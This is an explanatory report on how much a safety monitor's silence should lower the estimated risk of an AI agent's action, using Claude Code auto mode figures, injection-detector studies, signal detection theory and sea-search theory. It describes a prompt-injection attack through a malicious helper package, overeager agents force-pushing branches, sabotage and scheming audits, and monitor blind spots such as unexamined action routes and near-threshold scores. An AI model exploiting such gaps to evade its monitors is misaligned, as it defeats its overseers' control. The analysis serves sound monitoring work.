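# How much a silent safety monitor should lower the estimated risk of an agent action

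## What a monitor is and what its silence means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as opening web pages, editing files, running commands and sending messages. A safety monitor is anything that watches the agent and can raise an alarm. It may be a small classifier, a second language model, a probe that reads the agent's internal state, a set of rules, or a person. On most actions the monitor raises no alarm and the agent carries on. Working out how far that silence should lower the estimated chance of harm is a probability problem, like working out how far a negative test should lower the estimated chance of disease.

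Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get a project's tests running. The agent opens the project's web page and finds instructions to fetch the model files with a small helper package, then start the tests. It prepares a command that downloads and runs the helper. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, two monitors check these steps. A probe scans the page for planted instructions before the agent reads it, and a classifier reviews the command. Neither raises an alarm, so the command runs.

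Willison (2026), a developer who writes about language models, proposed nearly this case as an attack. In his version, the helper package is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. The command looks the same whether or not the package is malicious, and Willison was not sure how Claude Code's checks could ever stop the attack.

He was commenting on Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that these monitors would replace the developer's own approval in most new sessions. To support the change, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of them.

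So auto mode's silence is some evidence that a command is safe. The 11% is the share of dangerous commands that pass, not the chance that a passing command is dangerous. To estimate that chance, the developer also needs to know how common dangerous commands are among all the commands auto mode checks.

### What different monitors read

Prompt-injection monitors check the text coming in to an agent. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider has planted in a web page, email or file, hoping an agent will obey it as if it came from the user. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors. Most are small classifiers that screen every tool output (whatever a tool returns to the agent), and a typical deployment drops what they flag. Claude Code's probe instead leaves the text in place and attaches a warning. In Liu's tests, the share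 of harmless text that a detector flagged ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

Misuse monitors read requests and answers to catch users who seek harmful help, such as help with a chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains why reading the answer alone is not enough. Attackers had persuaded models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", and an answer about food flavorings looks harmless without the request that prompted it. Anthropic's newer system therefore reads the request and answer together. A probe that needs little compute first screens all traffic using the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while producing an answer. Over a month of live traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

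Deception monitors look for a model that pursues a goal of its own and conceals it. They can read the model's written reasoning, its activations or its actions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors that read only actions with monitors that also read the reasoning. The reasoning helped when the agent stated its hidden task there but left no trace of it in its tool calls. The paper still used only actions for its main results, because written reasoning may be unavailable or may misrepresent what drives the model. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested whether an activation probe adds any predictive power beyond what a capable reader could get from the agent's visible history. This is a reasonable test for any activation monitor, whatever harm it looks for.

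Auto mode's command classifier does not fit neatly under any of these headings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges what a command will affect, an injection has hijacked it, or it has a goal of its own. The classifier should block the action in all four cases. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose, which might persuade the classifier to approve the action, and the tool outputs, which might contain an injection.

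A monitor's silence can only be evidence about problems the monitor could have detected. If the probe flags nothing on a web page, the developer learns very little about whether an overeager agent is about to delete the wrong branch.

### Ten thousand actions

In this report, a harmful action is one that would do damage the user or operator had not agreed to, or that would help a user hurt others. An alarm is any block, warning or request for human review issued by the monitor. Silence is the absence of an alarm for any reason, including that the monitor never examined the action. The prior risk is the estimated probability of harm before the monitor's result is known, and the residual risk is the estimate after the monitor stays silent.

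*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a simple monitor that receives a safety score at each step and stays silent until the score first crosses a threshold, when it raises an alarm. A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions on which it raises an alarm. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions on which it stays silent, and its detection rate is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is calculated only from harmless actions and the miss rate only from harmful ones, so neither depends on how many actions of each kind there are.

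Anthropic's engineers measured both rates for an earlier version of the auto mode classifier. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in a hundred is harmful, ten thousand actions divide as follows. The one-in-a-hundred figure has no evidence behind it and was chosen only to give round numbers.

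| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 83 (detections) | 17 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 (false alarms) | 9,860 (correct silences) | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

A developer's command that has just passed the monitor is one of the 9,877 actions in the silence column. Of these, 17 are harmful, so the residual risk is 0.17%. Silence has cut the risk to roughly a sixth of the 1% prior.

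The general rule is easiest to see in odds, the number of harmful cases divided by the number of harmless ones. Before the verdict the odds of harm were 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. After silence they are 17 to 9,860, or 1 to 580. The 17 is 100 times the miss rate, and the 9,860 is 9,900 times the share of harmless actions that pass. Hence

$$\frac{17}{9{,}860} \approx \frac{100 \times 0.17}{9{,}900 \times 0.996} = \frac{100}{9{,}900} \times \frac{0.17}{0.996}$$

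and, with the numbers taken out,

$$\frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{no harm} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{no harm})} \times \frac{\text{miss rate}}{1 - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The monitor affects the result only through the last fraction, the negative likelihood ratio.

Silence lowers the odds of harm only when the last fraction is below one, which happens when the miss rate is smaller than one minus the false-alarm rate. In other words, the detection rate must exceed the false-alarm rate, so the monitor must be more likely to flag a harmful action than a harmless one. Silence doesn't change the odds if the monitor flags 30% of all actions at random or is switched off.

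Real monitors can come surprisingly close to this limit. Liu tested ProtectAI v2, a widely available injection detector, on tool outputs from the agent benchmark AgentDojo. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the detector flagged 0.5% of injected ones. Taken at face value, these rates make its silence very faint evidence of an attack. The gap could easily be chance, since there were only 432 injected outputs, but the result gives no reason to find the detector's silence reassuring.

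Human approval does a little better. The testers in the auto mode study approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic reports that ordinary users reject about 3% of permission requests. If we treat that 3% as the false-alarm rate, an approval lowers a prior risk of 1% to about 0.9%. This estimate is rough because the testers and users are different people and some of the users' rejections are surely justified.

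### When the prior does the work

In the table above, more than 99.8% of the actions that passed were harmless, mostly because the prior risk was only 1%. With the monitor turned off, all 10,000 actions would pass without an alert, and 99% of them would be harmless. In a workplace where only 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, the residual risk with the monitor off would be 0.1%, which is lower than the 0.17% that a working monitor achieved in the riskier workplace.

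A real audit shows the same thing. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors gave final verdicts on 55 sabotaged research assignments and 49 benign ones. They flagged 30 of the sabotaged assignments and 17 of the benign ones, where a flag means the auditor thought sabotage was at least 50% likely. The paper applies these rates to 10,000 assignments, 1% of them sabotaged, and estimates that auditors would flag about 55 sabotaged assignments and 3,435 benign ones. Of the roughly 6,510 unflagged assignments, about 45 would be sabotaged, a residual risk of 0.69%. Over 99% of the unflagged work would be clean, even though the auditors would have missed nearly half of the sabotage.

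Any residual risk therefore depends heavily on the prior, and estimates of the prior are poor. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best count of injections on the open web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Many of these were pranks or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. Even in the most vulnerable set-up they tested, models followed the injected instructions in only 8% of trials.

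The figure could still be too high or too low. A keyword search misses injections in unfamiliar wording. Agents also don't read pages at random, and Willison's attacker would put the instructions where a developer's agent is likely to look. The rate is also changing. A similar Google scan of successive snapshots of the web found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Injection is only one of the four causes, so a prior for the whole command also has to include honest mistakes and overreach.

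Other sources suggest priors thousands of times higher. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misbehaviour before it happens, assumes a rate of 8%. This is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper describes as only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. The rates in test sets are higher still. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share.

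Here is the risk that remains when the monitor is silent, for several of these priors, with the miss rate fixed at 17% and the false-alarm rate at 0.4%.

| Prior risk | Origin of the figure | Residual risk after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | Web pages with a confirmed injection (Khodayari and colleagues) | about 1 in 730,000 |
| 1% | Assumed above | 0.17% |
| 8% | Malicious user queries (*PreAct-Bench*) | 1.5% |
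| 50% | A test set with equal halves | 15% |
| 86% | Highest attack share in an audited test set (Abbasi and colleagues) | about 51% |

In the last row, an action that has passed the monitor is still slightly more likely to be harmful than not. The monitor's rates are the same in every row, but in practice they might shift with the prior, particularly if the monitor is a person. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* warns that auditors might behave differently if they knew sabotage was rare.

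The low prior that makes a detector's silence look reliable also makes its alarms look unreliable. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that at a 2% attack rate, one of their detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. An operator would think this detector nearly useless judging by its alarms and excellent judging by its silences, but wouldn't learn from either how often it misses attacks.

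Before applying the rule to the command that has just passed, a reader needs to know whether the monitor checked it, how often the monitor misses dangerous actions, what kind of attack it was tested on, and how independent it is of the other checks. According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the classifier doesn't check most file edits inside the working directory or most commands that match one of the user's own allow rules, so its silence on those is not a verdict. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, and Anthropic cautions that a later figure of 7%, from synthetic attacks, is not a miss rate for real traffic. Auto mode's 89% came from clearly dangerous commands, and a helper package with a plausible name is not clearly dangerous. In the tester study, the humans stopped 14% of all the dangerous commands they saw but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that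 auto mode let through, so a person who approves what auto mode has already passed adds less protection than that person's overall record would suggest.

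## Computing the update from one silent monitor

To apply the odds rule to an action that a monitor has let pass, convert the prior risk to odds by dividing it by one minus itself. Multiply by the negative likelihood ratio, then convert the new odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. With $p$ for the prior risk, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the result is

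$$\text{residual risk} = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Doctors can update on a negative test in the same way. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood-sugar test that counts 98 mg/dL or more as a sign of diabetes. The test detects 60% of diabetics and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, so its negative likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. If one person in ten has diabetes, the odds before the test are 0.11. A negative result lowers them to 0.047, a probability of about 4.5%.

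For most monitors, the residual risk is roughly the prior risk times the miss rate. This works because odds are close to probabilities when harm is rare, and the likelihood ratio is close to the miss rate when false alarms are rare. The approximation is poor at high priors. With a prior of 50% and a miss rate of 17%, it gives 8.5%, but the correct answer is about 15%.

### Auto mode in March 2026

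Auto mode's classifier checks shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services and the launch of further agents. In March 2026, it was a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stage 1 outputs a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Allowed actions run immediately. If stage 1 outputs "block", stage 2 processes the same input again, generates written reasoning and makes the final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the human takes over.

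Anthropic published error rates for stage 1 alone and for the full pipeline. It measured false alarms on the 10,000 tool calls already described, and misses on the 52 cases of overstepping (Anthropic calls these "overeager" actions) and on 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (sending private data out). The last column below assumes a prior risk of 1 in 1,000, chosen for illustration.

| Monitor and harm | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Negative likelihood ratio | Risk after silence |
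|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline, overeager | 17% | 0.4% | 0.17 | 1 in 5,900 |
| Full pipeline, exfiltration | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.057 | 1 in 17,500 |
| Stage 1 alone, overeager | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.072 | 1 in 13,900 |
| Stage 1 alone, exfiltration | 1.8% | 8.5% | 0.020 | 1 in 50,800 |

Each row covers one kind of harm. A command that could be harmful in either way needs a prior for each, and its total remaining risk is the sum of the two residual risks. If the prior of 1 in 1,000 is half overeagerness and half exfiltration, silence from the full pipeline lowers the total to about 1 in 8,800, and three quarters of the remaining risk is from overeagerness.

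The two rates in each row come from different data, and the formula assumes that both apply to the actions being judged. An error in the false-alarm rate has little effect. If a user's work set off false alarms 5% of the time instead of 0.4%, the ratio for overeager actions would rise only from 0.171 to 0.179. An error in the miss rate matters far more, because doubling the miss rate doubles the ratio. The data include only 52 overeager actions, so the gap between 6.6% and 17% is just five or six cases.

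Both miss rates are also averages over many actions, and a particular action can be much harder to judge. Willison's helper package is an extreme case because the command looks the same whether the package is benign or malicious. The classifier is equally likely to stay silent in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is one and its silence is no evidence either way.

These figures are out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic described a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to the 7% mentioned earlier. The announcement doesn't include a new false-alarm rate, but any rate below 10% would put the ratio for these attacks between 0.070 and 0.078.

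In the March table, silence from stage 1 alone is stronger evidence of safety than silence from the full pipeline, by a factor of more than two. This seems odd, since only stage 2 can reason.

### Separation and threshold

Signal detection theory explains how silence from a better monitor can be less informative than silence from a worse one. The theory, developed in the 1950s, describes how well an observer, human or machine, can tell a faint signal from noise. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* begins with a person on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps. The sounds and shapes in the fog provide some evidence that somebody is there. This evidence is stronger on average when somebody is there, but it varies, so it is sometimes strong when the street is empty and weak when someone is walking by.

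In the standard model the strength of the evidence is a single number. Its values follow one bell curve when there is no signal, and another of the same width but with a higher centre when there is. For a monitor, the number is a suspicion score. Harmless actions make up the lower curve and harmful actions the upper one. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d prime"), and it measures how well the monitor separates the two groups. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $c$, measured from the centre of the harmless curve. Then

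$$f = 1 - \Phi(c), \qquad m = \Phi(c - d')$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. False alarms are the part of the harmless curve above the threshold, and misses are the part of the harmful curve below it.

Conversely, the detection and false-alarm rates determine $d'$ through the formula $d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$. In Landy's example, an observer correctly reports 47 of 60 signals and wrongly reports a signal in 21 of 60 trials without one. The two $z$ values are 0.784 and −0.385, so $d'$ is 1.17.

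Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A larger $d'$ moves the curve towards the upper left corner, where detection is perfect and there are no false alarms. The threshold determines one point on the curve. Forrest (1975) calls this the operating point in *Some Notes on Search, Detection and Localization Modeling*, a text on sonar and naval search.

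Applied to overeager actions, the formula gives stage 1 a $d'$ of about 2.9 and a threshold of 1.37. The full pipeline has a $d'$ of about 3.6 and a threshold of 2.65. So stage 2 does make the monitor better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but the threshold has also moved a long way up. The model can separate the two effects:

| Separation | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Negative likelihood ratio |
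|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (2.9) | 8.5% | 6.6% (measured) | 0.072 |
| Stage 1 (2.9) | 0.4% | 41% (model) | 0.41 |
| Full pipeline (3.6) | 0.4% | 17% (measured) | 0.17 |
| Full pipeline (3.6) | 8.5% | 1.3% (model) | 0.014 |

Without stage 2's reasoning, cutting false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% would have meant missing about two in five overeager actions. Anthropic could in principle have used that reasoning to make silence five times stronger as evidence of safety while keeping the 8.5% rate. Instead, it reduced false alarms, so auto mode wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250 rather than about one in twelve. That is a sensible choice for a product meant to interrupt users less, but an action that passes is less likely to be safe than it would have been at the old rate.

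The modelled rows are only a guide. Auto mode's two stages give verdicts, but the model treats each set-up as a single score with a movable threshold. Some of the measured separation may also come from differences between the harmful and harmless datasets. The signal and noise curves may also differ in width. Landy describes a case in which the signal curve is three times as wide as the noise curve. Very low scores are then more likely to come from a signal than from noise, and the best rule is to raise an alarm at both ends of the scale. Something similar could happen with harmful actions because they vary widely.

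Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh show that the negative likelihood ratio is the slope of a straight line from the operating point to the upper right corner of the ROC plot. If the curve flattens steadily as it rises, raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes that line steeper, so the monitor's silence becomes weaker evidence that the action is safe.

### What a recorded score adds

"No alarm" covers every score below the threshold, and the negative likelihood ratio averages over all of them. Someone who knows the actual score can estimate the risk more accurately than by using that ratio.

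*Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (Tanner, 1961) gives a short proof, credited to Fox, that the observer needs only the ratio of an observation's probability under "signal" to its probability under "noise". Suppose the observer wants to maximize the detection rate minus some weight $W$ times the false-alarm rate. Raising an alarm on a given observation adds its probability under "signal" to this total and subtracts $W$ times its probability under "noise". The total is therefore largest if the observer raises an alarm exactly when the ratio is at least $W$. The ratio at the observed score is also the factor by which to multiply the prior odds.

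In the equal-width model, the ratio at a score $s$ is

$$\text{LR}(s) = \exp\left(s\,d' - \frac{d'^2}{2}\right)$$

The likelihood ratio for a score equals one halfway between the centres of the two score distributions, where their curves cross. Scores below that point lower the odds of harm, and scores above it raise them. For a monitor with the full pipeline's $d'$ of 3.6 and threshold of 2.65, the curves cross at 1.8, so a score between 1.8 and 2.65 raises the odds of harm without triggering an alarm. Just below the threshold, the likelihood ratio is about 21, which raises a prior risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 48. A developer told only that there was no alarm would estimate the risk at 1 in 5,900.

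The ratio at an exact score is hard to measure, because no test has many results at exactly that score. A band of scores is more practical. Take a labelled test set, count the share of harmful actions whose scores fall in the band, and divide by the share of harmless ones that do. On the ROC plot the result is the slope of the line between the band's two ends. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh's figures for the blood-sugar test show how much this can change a negative result:

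| Result of the test | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Any negative (below 98) | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| Below 93 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 93 to 98 | 1.17 | 11.5% |

A person whose result is just under the cut-off has tested negative and is slightly more likely to have diabetes than before the test.

The same calculation works with the measured rates for auto mode's two stages. An action can pass because stage 1 allowed it, or because stage 1 flagged it and stage 2 cleared it. Of overeager actions, 17% pass overall and 6.6% pass at stage 1, so 10.4% are flagged and then cleared. Of harmless actions, stage 1 flags 8.5% and 0.4% are still blocked after stage 2, so 8.1% are flagged and then cleared. The likelihood ratio for "flagged, then cleared" is therefore about 1.3 for overeager actions. For exfiltration it is about 0.5. Stage 2's approval roughly cancels the effect of stage 1's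 flag on the estimated risk of an overeager action. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, that risk is 1 in 780 if stage 2 cleared the action after a flag, and 1 in 13,900 if stage 1 allowed it.

Both actions run without an alarm, so the user can't tell them apart. But about three in five of the missed overeager actions are among the roughly 8% of passing actions that stage 2 cleared. An operator with time to review only some of the silent actions should start with those, and could check whether the user really agreed to each one. Anthropic's review found that in most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, for example by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push over a branch's history.

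*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* calculates how much information is lost when a test result is reduced to positive or negative. In its worked example, 20% of patients are ill, and the results for ill and healthy patients form two equal bell curves one standard deviation apart. The exact result yields 0.106 bits of information on average, and the best single cut-off yields 0.071, a loss of about a third. The loss was also about a third for a real exercise test for heart disease. To avoid it, users need to know which scores correspond to points on the ROC curve. According to *Likelihood Ratio Approach and Clinical Interpretation of Laboratory Tests*, makers of medical tests usually omit those scores and publish only the curve, or even only the area under it and the cut-off.

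### Why AUROC and accuracy do not fit the formula

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of how good a detector is. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.94 does not imply a miss rate of around 6%, or any other particular miss rate, because AUROC summarizes the whole curve, including thresholds at which a monitor would flag half of all harmless actions. The negative likelihood ratio depends on a single point on that curve.

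Estimating that point from the equal-width model, in which $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUROC})$, can give badly wrong answers. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows this with detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation in the language model with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Here are its results on SAA, a family of attacks that add a specially constructed suffix to the request, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts. The predictions are calculated from the equal-width model.

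| Protected model | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection, predicted | Detection, measured | Ratio, predicted | Ratio, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 5.4% | 73% | 11.4% | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 3.2% | 55% | 0.2% | 0.47 | 1.03 |

On Llama-3, the detector flagged one of 500 attacks and 16 of 500 harmless prompts, so its silence is, if anything, very slight evidence of an SAA attack, even though its AUROC is above 0.9.

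The Llama-2 result arose because the attacks scored higher than the great majority of harmless prompts, which produces a high AUROC, but most of them fell just short of the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the detector flagged 38 of the 500 harmless prompts instead of 27 raised detection from 11.4% to 100%. On this test set, that change reduced the negative likelihood ratio from 0.94 to zero. The band between the two thresholds holds 88.6% of the attacks and 2.2% of the harmless prompts, so a score in that band, though too low to trigger the original alarm, multiplies the odds of this attack by about 40. That factor is rough because it rests on eleven harmless prompts, but it raises the odds, whereas knowing only that there was no alarm slightly lowers them.

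Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, fails for a different reason, which is that it mixes the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in proportions set by how common harm is in the test data. With auto mode's March rates for overeager actions, accuracy would be 91% on a test set that was half harmful actions and half harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, it would be 99.6%. A monitor that was switched off would score 99.9% on that second test set, because it would be right about every harmless action.

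The formula needs the miss rate at the threshold the operator uses, because the miss rate changes with the threshold. Developers often choose that threshold by what Forrest calls the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which maximizes detection while keeping the false-alarm rate within an acceptable limit. This criterion sets no limit on the miss rate. When false alarms were limited to 1%, none of the detectors in *Beyond AUROC* that read a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families, though their average AUROC reached 0.962.

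A threshold can also produce a different false-alarm rate in use than its developer intended. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the model it protected. An operator facing that many false alarms would probably raise the threshold, and the published detection rate would no longer apply. For example, a simple linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of real users' harmless prompts at the original threshold and caught 95.4% of attacks, for a negative likelihood ratio of 0.057. After the researchers reset the threshold on real prompts, the probe flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones and caught 70.5% of attacks, for a ratio of 0.31. An operator who reset the threshold but kept using the old detection rate would underestimate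 the residual risk by a factor of more than five.

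## Allowing for actions the monitor never examined

Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from actions that Anthropic ran through the classifier. In use, many actions never reach it, including most file edits in the working directory. To estimate how much silence should lower the risk in general, an operator therefore needs both the monitor's miss rate and its coverage, which is the share of harmful actions that it examines with a real chance of catching them.

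People who search for things lost at sea face the same problem, and a branch of applied mathematics called search theory deals with it. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory to a US Navy research group that wanted an efficient way to detect hostile submarines during the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed its general form, and coastguards later adopted it for rescue work.

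### What an unsuccessful search leaves behind

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a simplified guide to Koopman's work, bases its account of search on two probabilities. The probability of containment is the chance that the object is in the area searched. The probability of detection is the chance that the searchers find it if it is there. Their product is the probability that the search succeeds.

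Suppose a life raft has a 60% chance of being in a certain area, and a search of that area would find it 75% of the time if it were there. The search therefore has a 45% chance of success. If it finds nothing, 15% of the original probability is left inside the area, and the 40% outside is unchanged. Dividing each by their total of 55% gives a 27% chance that the raft is inside the area and a 73% chance that it is outside.

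The same calculation works for any number of areas. If area $j$ has probability $p_j$ before the search and a detection probability of $d_j$, its probability after an unsuccessful search is

$$p_j' = \frac{p_j\,(1-d_j)}{\sum_k p_k\,(1-d_k)}$$

An area that nobody searched has $d = 0$, so it keeps its whole weight in the numerator and its share of the total goes up.

Searching the same area of sea again doesn't reduce the chance that the object is elsewhere. In another of the guide's examples, an area has a 75% chance of containing the object, and searchers cover it twice, with detection probabilities of 60% and 70%. This leaves 9% of the original probability inside the area and the full 25% outside it. A third and fourth search could remove most of the 9% but none of the 25%. The guide warns that if searchers find nothing despite a high calculated chance of success, they may be looking in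 the wrong place.

The detection probability within an area depends on how the searchers move. Suppose a searcher follows a path of length $L$ through an area of size $A$ and always finds the object if it lies within a strip of width $W$ centred on the path. Cut the path into $n$ pieces and scatter them at random. Each piece sweeps an area of $WL/n$, so it misses the object with probability $1 - WL/(nA)$. The chance that all $n$ pieces miss is that number to the power $n$, which approaches $e^{-WL/A}$ as $n$ grows. For random search, therefore,

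$$d = 1 - e^{-C}, \qquad C = \frac{WL}{A}$$

The guide calls $C$ the coverage factor. It measures effort per unit of area and can exceed one, so it differs from a monitor's coverage. With a $C$ of one, random search finds the object 63% of the time. The same searcher flying evenly spaced parallel tracks would find it every time, because the tracks would not overlap.

The formula also applies to human reviewers who open agent sessions at random without recording which ones someone has already read. After they have made as many picks as there are sessions, about 37% of the sessions are still unread. With a shared checklist, they would have read every session for the same effort.

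In a random search, the chance of missing the target falls exponentially as the search path lengthens, because each piece of the path is an independent chance to detect it. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, similarly treated a lookout's separate glimpses as essentially independent trials. Running a classifier a second time on the same command adds much less than a second glimpse does, because whatever misled it the first time is still in the text.

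### The floor under the miss rate

For a monitor, the probability of containment becomes the coverage $c$, and the probability of detection becomes one minus the miss rate $m$ on examined actions. Take 100 harmful actions, a coverage of 90% and a miss rate of 17%. Ten actions never reach the monitor. It examines the other 90 and misses about 15 of them, so about 25 of the 100 pass. In general,

$$\text{overall miss rate} = (1-c) + c\,m$$

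The overall miss rate can't fall below $1-c$, however good the monitor becomes. The table shows this rate for three levels of performance on examined actions. The lowest coverage, 64%, comes from a stress test of auto mode described below.

| Coverage | Misses 17% of examined actions | Misses 8.5% | Misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 8.5% | 0% |
| 99% | 18% | 9.4% | 1% |
| 90% | 25% | 18% | 10% |
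| 64% | 47% | 41% | 36% |

If a monitor has 90% coverage and an overall miss rate of 25%, halving the misses on examined actions lowers the overall rate to about 18%. Raising coverage to 99% without changing the classifier has the same effect.

False alarms also occur only on examined actions. If the monitor examines a share $h$ of harmless actions and flags a share $f$ of those, the negative likelihood ratio for an action about which nothing is known except that there was no alarm is

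$$\frac{(1-c) + c\,m}{1 - h f}$$

With 90% coverage of both harmful and harmless actions, and auto mode's March rates for overeager actions, the ratio is 0.25, so a prior risk of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 1 in 3,900. Someone who can look up whether the classifier ran should use the risk for that case instead of the average. The risk is 1 in 5,900 if it ran and still 1 in 1,000 if it didn't. In this example, the unexamined tenth of actions contains about 40% of the harmful actions that get through, so it is an obvious place to focus review.

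In most sea searches the object certainly exists, so the probability that an unsuccessful search removes from one area must go to the others. An agent's action, however, may be harmless. Most of the probability that silence removes from "harmful and examined" goes to "harmless", and "harmful and unexamined" gains only slightly. Silence can therefore lower the total risk even when it doesn't reduce the risk from unexamined actions.

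Coverage is also only an average over the kinds of harm that an operator expects. Hong distinguishes the subjective probability of detection, which averages over the places where the searcher thinks the object might be, from the true probability, which depends on where it is. For the life raft, the subjective probability was 45%, while the true probability was 75% if the raft was in the searched area and zero if it wasn't. Likewise, a monitor with 90% coverage can't catch an attack that uses a route it doesn't check, and an attacker who knows the route can use it every time.

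### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. From its last reported position and the end of its automatic messages, French investigators worked out that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of that position. Four searches failed to find it:

1. Aircraft and ships looked for floating debris and found none for almost six days.
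2. Two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons attached to the two flight recorders.
3. In August 2009 a French research vessel towed a side-looking sonar over an area south of the last known position.
4. In April and May 2010 teams with sonar searched a rectangle that oceanographers had described as a 95% confidence zone, then moved on to waters south and west of it.

The investigators then asked search analysts to map where the wreck might still be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. The analysts combined three starting distributions. The first, weighted 35%, was uniform over the 40-mile circle. The second, also weighted 35%, came from nine earlier accidents in which an airliner lost control at cruising height. The third, weighted 30%, came from tracing recovered bodies backwards through estimated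 winds and currents. The analysts drew 75,000 possible positions from the mixture. For each failed search, they multiplied each position's weight by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.

Past searches had shown that searchers' estimates of their own performance, based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' judgement, tend to be optimistic, so the analysts capped every sensor's detection probability at 0.9. They gave the sonar searches 0.9 and considered this conservative, partly because the sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor, which confirmed that it was working.

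The surface search needed a larger correction. Using Coast Guard tables for spotting a four-man raft from the air, the analysts calculated a probability $q$ that the flights would have missed debris from each position. But on those figures the searchers should have found something within six days. The analysts therefore put a 0.7 probability on the search having been ineffective for most of that time, for reasons unknown to them, and used

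$$\text{chance of missing the debris} = 0.7 + 0.3\,q$$

This is the coverage formula with coverage 0.3 and miss rate $q$. Where the tables gave a 10% chance of a miss, the analysts used 73%. Six days without a sighting therefore changed the probabilities on the map far less than they would have if the analysts had used the tables' figure.

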